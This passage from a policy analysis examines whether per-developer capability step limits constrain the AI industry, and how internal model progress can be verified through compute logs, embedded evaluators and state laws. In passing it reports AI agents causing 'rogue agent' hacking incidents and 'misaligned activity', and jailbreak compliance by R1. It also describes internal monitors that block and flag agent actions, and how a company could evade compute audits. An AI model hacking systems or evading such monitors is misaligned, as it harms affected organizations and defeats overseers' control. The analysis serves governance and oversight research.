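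Anthropic has also paused alone, though it didn't disclose this at first. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in July. 千龙网 adds that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. This loss is easier to measure than a lost lead, because those engineers would otherwise have been building products for Anthropic to sell.

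## Whether one developer's small steps limit the whole industry's

A developer that keeps its own capability steps small doesn't prevent its rivals from taking large ones. Its restraint limits the industry only if the others imitate it, depend on its research, or have to obey the same rule.

The frontier step is the gap between a new model and the best model any developer had before it. It can be much smaller than the developer's own step but never larger, because the best earlier model is at least as good as the developer's last one.

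### Two companies on the same scale

Suppose companies A and B both start with a model at level 1 on a capability scale. A moves to levels 2, 3 and 4, with a full review at each. B stays at level 1, then jumps directly to either level 4 or level 6.

| New model | Developer's own step | Frontier step |
|---|---|---|
| A goes from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4 | 1 each time | 1 each time |
| B goes from 1 to 4 | 3 | 0 |
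| B goes from 1 to 6 | 5 | 2 |

If B jumps to level 4, the world gains no new ability, but B's safety team faces a model three levels above any it has handled. If B jumps to level 6, the frontier moves two levels at once, and A's caution does not prevent it.

If every developer had to limit its own steps to one level, the industry's frontier could not advance by more than one level at a time either. Each new model would be at most one level above an older model from the same developer, and that older model was no better than the industry's best. This guarantee fails if one capable developer ignores the rule.

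A regulator could instead measure every step from the best model anywhere. With a limit of one level, B could then go straight from 1 to 5. That would protect the world from sudden new abilities, but B's safety team would have to handle a four-level jump. Measuring from each developer's own model protects both the world and the safety team, but B then needs three reviewed steps to reach level 4 while A moves further ahead. B would have reason to suspect that A supported the rule to keep its lead.

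### How a follower catches up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested distillation in its January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. It trained one copy of an open 32-billion-parameter model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on examples generated with R1. The first scored 47% on a mathematics competition and the second 73%, so copying a stronger model worked much better than repeating the kind of training that had produced it.

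Theft is an even faster way to catch up. Stealing the leader's model weights closes the whole gap at once, but a thief who gets only the algorithms still needs chips to use them.

Copying brings B roughly to level 4. To reach level 6, B needs its own research and a lot of computing power. In testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that in September 2025 Anthropic had stopped serving companies whose majority owners were headquartered in restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves were based.

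A developer that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. On those figures, Chinese developers would advance at only a third to two thirds of their current pace without a leader to copy. One developer's restraint therefore limits a rival to some extent, though probably less when the rival is a company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which makes many discoveries of its own.

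### DeepSeek's leap in January 2025

R1 is a well-documented catch-up leap. DeepSeek's paper reports that R1 scored 80% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 39% for V3, the model DeepSeek had released a month earlier, and 79% for OpenAI's o1. R1 therefore improved on DeepSeek's previous model by about 41 points but advanced the frontier by less than one point. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that three to five companies had been able to build frontier or near-frontier models, all of them in the US, and that there was now one in China as well.

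The safety work didn't keep up. DeepSeek's paper describes some training to make R1 harmless but reports no tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei told Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, that R1 had done worse than basically any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models will provide information about biological weapons, although he didn't think R1 was dangerous yet. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the test.

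Both critics had an interest in the result, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the US government sees China as a rival. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for the choice of test questions to explain. Not all followers neglect safety, either. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score somewhat.

### Whether safety lessons travel as easily as capabilities

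If B can learn from A's reviews, its leap is less of a leap. Suppose B can use a share b of what A learned about the levels that A has already passed. The part of the leap for which B is unprepared is then:

unprepared distance = frontier step + (1 − b) × (own step − frontier step)

As in the earlier calculation for splitting a step, the next table assumes that one level of unprepared distance carries a 1% risk and that doubling the distance quadruples the risk. It leaves out the fixed risk that comes with every new model.

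| Share of A's lessons that B can use | Risk if B leaps from 1 to 4 | Risk if B leaps from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 25% |
| Half | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| All | 0% | 4% |

A's three single steps carry a total risk of 3%, so B does as well as A if it can use about 42% of A's lessons. B has no lessons to use beyond level 4, and even with everything A knows, its leap to level 6 is riskier than all of A's steps combined.

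Nobody has measured b, but there are reasons to expect safety lessons to transfer between developers less well than capabilities. B can use a benchmark to check whether it has copied a skill, but its tests may miss a hidden fault. A monitor trained on one company's models may not work on another's, just as one of the best methods in Wen and colleagues' experiment failed to carry over to a larger model. Safeguards also cost money for as long as they run, so a follower in a hurry may leave out even the ones it understands.

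News of failures spreads more easily between developers, because one developer can learn that a failure is possible without having another's model, data or staff. For example, OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records and find similar incidents.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that restraint spreads through what he calls the "Race to the Top," in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the others to match it. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of such a practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

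Safety frameworks are the best example of one developer's practice spreading to others. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

That is good evidence that a document can spread from one developer to others. A slower pace is harder to imitate, and the record there is less encouraging. The three companies that had tied safety tests to multiples of effective compute all later loosened that link. The account of the recruits also comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in it and doesn't list the practices that spread this way.

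Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that takes small steps to set an example may first have to take some large ones to be worth imitating. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

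The opposing argument is that a developer that holds back gives up the lead to others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

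The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to aim for the industry-wide measures only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as Anthropic (2026) describes in its record of changes.

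Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI still calls the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

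A careless release by a rival can loosen OpenAI's requirements, while careful behavior by rivals can tighten Anthropic's. If every company had a clause like OpenAI's, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry, though the clause's conditions would slow this down. If they all had a clause like Anthropic's instead, they might all be willing to hold back, but each could wait for proof that the others had started.

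Many outsiders took Anthropic's change as a broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider companies' safety commitments worthless and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If other companies imitate Anthropic, as the Race to the Top assumes, we should expect them to imitate its retreat too.

A step limit that makes an exception when a rival gets ahead would need careful wording. Suppose developer A may advance only one capability level at a time, and developer B reaches level 6 while A is at level 4. Letting A jump to level 6 wouldn't move the frontier, but A's safety team would face an unreviewed two-level step when competition gave it the least time to prepare. A better exception might let A shorten its commercial preparations but still require a review at level 5.

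### Agreements between competitors

The companies could avoid waiting for one another by agreeing on a common limit, but in the US such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly closely resembles one.

When Amodei called for coordination on September 12, 2026, he wrote that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and needed government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed the same day. Altman soon added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google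 DeepMind for several weeks.

Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, on September 18. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to regulation or to a company that slows down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). On their theory, a developer may limit its own steps as much as it likes but may not agree with a competitor that both will do so.

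The government showed little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new rules. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside government made the same charge, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

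Antitrust specialists are almost as wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects opinions from a group of specialists, and hardly any of them want Congress to exempt AI from antitrust law. One points to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement.

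A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies in court. One of the specialists cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies can probably share test methods and incident reports at fairly low legal risk, but an agreement that no company's next model will exceed its last by more than a set amount is much closer to what the lawsuit alleges. A limit imposed by law would avoid this problem because each company would be obeying the government and would need no agreement with its rivals.

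### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord on frontier models. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general.) The accord calls on companies to set up four layers of control:

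- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of these layers limits how far a new model may exceed the last. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It also doesn't change antitrust law, which would take an act of Congress.

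Still, the accord gives some support to the idea that good practices spread. Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and Amodei writes that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and there they could discuss how to measure a capability step even if they can't safely agree on a maximum.

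### Whether the US can afford to slow down

A US law could bind every American developer but not Chinese ones. David Sacks objected in August 2026 that an AI regulator would handicap the US against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026). The administration's 2025 action plan also described AI as a race for global dominance (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), though US policy has since become more cautious. The US and Chinese governments now have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful after an accident but doesn't limit how capable new models can be.

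The research group Forethought argues that the US has room to slow down because its main advantage is computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this worth more than a research lead of a few months. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, since many experiments have to wait for the results of others, but Parrack thinks a 3.5-fold advantage could make research about 1.9 times as fast. A US company could then match its Chinese rival's pace with about 29% of its own computing power (1 / 3.5) and spend much of the rest on safety and security.

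The US would also keep its advantage if the two countries' models became equally good. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the US has nine. If each country spends half a unit on research, the US has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four US companies each spent half a unit on separate research, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

Parrack adds that a slower pace may cause less delay than it appears to. Accidents had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through forced pauses and a canceled release, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. A slower pace would also give US companies time to protect their weights and algorithms, which China could otherwise steal, erasing the US lead overnight. All of this depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which could shrink if export controls on chips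 failed.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the US has some room to slow down but thinks it isn't nearly enough. It estimates that the US could gain a year or so by slowing down alone. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He faults Amodei for implying that the right choices in the US could make the risk very small.

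These two positions are compatible, because Parrack asks whether the US would lose its advantage over China, while Lifland asks whether anyone in either country would build an AI that people can't control. Having nine times as much AI helps defenders against an attacker only if they can trust their own models. The US lead also wouldn't undo an accident in which a Chinese developer lost control of a model.

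Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what to do next. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. The AI Futures Project believes that an international agreement could provide years and perhaps decades of extra time. It would also leave both sides with a large stock of unused chips, creating a dangerous overhang if the agreement collapsed.

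Without a deal, a slower pace in the US can make the next step at the frontier larger. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind US companies and makes a leap worth a year of progress. The frontier then moves by six months. If US companies had slowed down until their lead was gone, the same leap would move the frontier by a full year.

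## Whether steps inside a company can be seen from outside

A developer that keeps its steps small can expect rivals to do the same only if they can see that it has, but most of the evidence is still inside the company. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts that include three models it had trained but not released, from August, September and November. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The November model is also the most capable one that Anthropic's staff now use, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts.

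OpenAI's loss curve also ends with an unreleased model. Its loss is 0.732, compared with 0.761 for the public GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate METR found for 2026, the difference equals a little over two months of progress. Anthropic has no index score for this model, so even one of OpenAI's closest competitors can't tell how capable it is.

### How public and internal steps come apart

Anthropic's charts make it possible to compare the two series over the same three months.

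| Month (2026) | Best public Claude model | Its score | Unreleased model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Someone who followed only the releases saw gains of 2.8 and then 2.0 points, while the unreleased models gained 6.0 and then 4.5. Under a limit of five points per step, the released models would have complied, but the unreleased ones would have broken it in September. These figures are rough, and the charts don't show whether each unreleased model was built from the one before.

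A company can have ordinary reasons to hold back its best model. The model may cost too much to run for millions of customers, its safeguards may not be ready, or it may be unfinished. The August model's loss was 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which came out in November and scores 3.6 points higher on the index. Anthropic may therefore have had a pretrained model about as good as Fable 5.2's three months before the public got one.

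Public steps can also look larger than internal ones. If Anthropic's next release matches its November model, the public will see a 6.9-point jump, though the last internal step was only 4.5 points. A company could train ten models, each one point better than the last, review each one fully, and release only the tenth. Outsiders would see a ten-point jump and might wrongly accuse the company of recklessness.

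### Power, chips and the size of a training run

Outsiders can study a data center using satellite images and power permits, and can estimate a company's chip purchases from what suppliers report. They can use a site's power supply to calculate how much training it could do. A site with 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 chips if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, the site reaches 10^26 operations in about 40 days, and a one-gigawatt site would reach it in about four days.

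This calculation gives the most that a company could have done at the site. Outsiders can't tell from power use whether the chips were training a new model, running small experiments or answering customers. Suppose they know that a company's chips can perform 10^28 operations a year, but can only say that its largest training run used between 1% and 30% of that. The run then took between 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 operations. That range covers almost five doublings, which is too wide to enforce a two-fold limit.

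Such estimates are better suited to checking a company's total computing capacity. They could reveal a large data center that the company had left out of its reports, or show that its stock of chips had grown faster than a limit on computing growth allowed.

### The Claude models that took less than 10^26 operations

On the day Anthropic published its charts, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computation goes into training its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He acknowledged that disclosing this would hurt Anthropic somewhat against its competitors.

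The statement exposed how fragile outside estimates are. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI hardware, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He works partly from what the models would cost to run at plausible profit margins, which gives him an idea of their size. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he revised two of his assumptions. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token shows how much they matter. If N is the number of parameters active for each token, and r is the number of training tokens per active parameter, then:

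operations ≈ 6 × r × N²

Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 floating-point operations. His new guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much, a difference of two doublings. Both sets of assumptions had seemed compatible with the public evidence, and he changed his mind only because someone inside the company had spoken.

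McCandlish didn't name the models, and his statement could be true even if Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 operations to train, as Nesov suspects they did. But the statement covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic isn't getting below that threshold by leaving out the later stages.

backslashN, who wrote the post, worries about what this means for international agreements. Some proposed agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and a secret project becomes easier if a dangerous model needs fewer chips. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

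### Benchmark trends and published results

Anyone can test a public model, so benchmark scores are the most reliable outside evidence of how much capability increases from one public model to the next. They can also show changes in the pace of progress. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration on Epoch's public index to April 2024.

But the trend line depends on which models are in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes the usual method, which is to include each model that beat every previous release. A model that a company never releases doesn't appear, and one that it releases late appears months after its staff began using it. Leaving out unreleased models can change the result. METR found a faster acceleration at Anthropic than the company's own system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Globaia, a site that tracks AI progress,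 explains that this was mainly because METR could include newer, unreleased models.

Public benchmarks are also a poor guide to how fast the next step is coming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

Published results can show that an unreleased model exists and has some remarkable ability, as OpenAI's geometry result did in May. But that result didn't show outsiders how often the model failed at similar problems. A company that wanted to hide a large step could also withhold its results.

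### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside this definition.

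SB 53 probably covers Anthropic itself, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents don't apply to models below the threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

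Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. This would cover more of its own models, and it expects to be affected more than most competitors because it considers its training more efficient. The lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem for long, though. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit its research speed. He adds that computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

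SB 53 requires less public disclosure about models that only a company's own staff use than about models released to the public. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it makes the model available to outsiders.

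New York's law follows California's closely, but it allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law requires a company to disclose how much more capable an internal model is than the last. Even a quarterly summary can be slow to reveal such a gain. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 index points between August and November, and all of that gain could occur between two summaries.

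SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a catastrophic danger. An employee could therefore alert the authorities to a model the company hadn't mentioned, though such reports are more likely to expose a scandal than to provide regular measurements.

### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

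To measure the share of research that AI performs, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude models rate each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude led 1% of the work in March and 26% by August, where leading means doing most of a task from a general request, with a person approving the result. No part of the work was fully automated. The models' ratings exactly matched staff members' ratings 59% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task matched only 35% of the time, so the ratings depend a lot on judgment.

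People see little of this work. Globaia reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another reviews everything afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Classifiers select about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, for human review.

Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. If work helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work, so the true share may be somewhat higher. One week is too short to show a trend.

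None of the three figures measures the size of a step. A sudden rise in the share of work that Claude leads might mean that staff had received a much stronger model, or that they had found better ways to use the old one. The figures are more useful for judging speed and for checking whether oversight keeps up as models do more. Anthropic built the measuring tools itself and has asked for outside verification and shared definitions.

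### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Larsen and Dean, who proposed the cap on research compute, also designed a system for verifying it. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, how many chip-hours it took, and whether its results fed into training. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how many were idle, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

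The same logs could help enforce a ratio rule, because they record the computation behind each training run. They would also show whether staff had used a new model for research during its waiting period.

The obvious way to cheat is to leave some chips out of the log. Suppose an auditor counts a million H100s, which provide 168 million chip-hours a week, but the log accounts for only 150 million. At the rate assumed above, the company could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in the missing 18 million chip-hours, enough over four weeks to train a model right at the legal threshold. Outside evidence such as purchase records and power meter readings can show how many chips the log should cover, though not what those chips were doing.

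Logs don't measure capability, so to enforce a ratio rule, the auditor would also need to see the small experiments behind the company's efficiency estimate, and those experiments are among a company's most valuable secrets.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Amodei thinks the key to verifying any promise about pacing is to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". They would report incidents, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to allowing this access in September without waiting for others, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment.

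By mid-October, six METR employees were working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

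METR had already shown why outside checks of a company's account are useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no."

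The August risk report had a similar weakness. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2," and readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

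### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, is the most thorough outside look at a frontier company so far. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

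METR's estimate of a roughly two-fold acceleration is based partly on Anthropic's capability index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterward. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzed the data, and was 1.4-fold when METR included models from other developers. The 1.4-fold figure could be more accurate if Anthropic had merely been catching up with the frontier, but it could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

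METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Outsiders who watched only power and chips would therefore have missed it.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason in a debate about pacing, since a rival could use a description of better algorithms to take a larger step. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

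METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. A cap on research compute would require that figure. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

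A second evaluator could reduce the need to trust METR alone. Anthropic plans to admit several organizations. If two teams read the same secret evidence and separately reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be more convincing than one team's conclusion.

A step limit should also be easier to verify in public than an estimate of what is speeding up research. The checker needs to announce only how far the new model is above the reference model, which reveals little about how the company achieved it. Anthropic published the index scores of three unreleased models a month after METR's report, so it evidently doesn't consider such scores too dangerous to share. An embedded evaluator could confirm the scores by running the tests itself.

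### What a checker would need for each limit

| Limit | What an outside checker would need to see | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio between training runs | Operations used in both runs, and the experiments behind the efficiency estimate | The company; METR has seen data on compute and algorithms at Anthropic but can't publish much of it |
| Maximum drop in pretraining loss | Both models' losses on the same secret text | The company; the public sees the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish |
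| Review at checkpoints during a run | Every checkpoint's date, test results and the decision that followed | The company; the EU's AI Office can see the planned schedule of companies that signed the EU code |
| Limit on internal deployment, or a waiting period | Scores of the new and reference models, the date training ended, and logs of which models staff use for research | The company; embedded METR staff can see some of this at Anthropic |
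| Maximum gain at public release | Scores of both public models under the same conditions | Anyone with access to both models, but only after release |
| Maximum total gain from continuous updates | A working copy of the reference version, and the updated system with its tools and memory | The company; users usually see only the current version |
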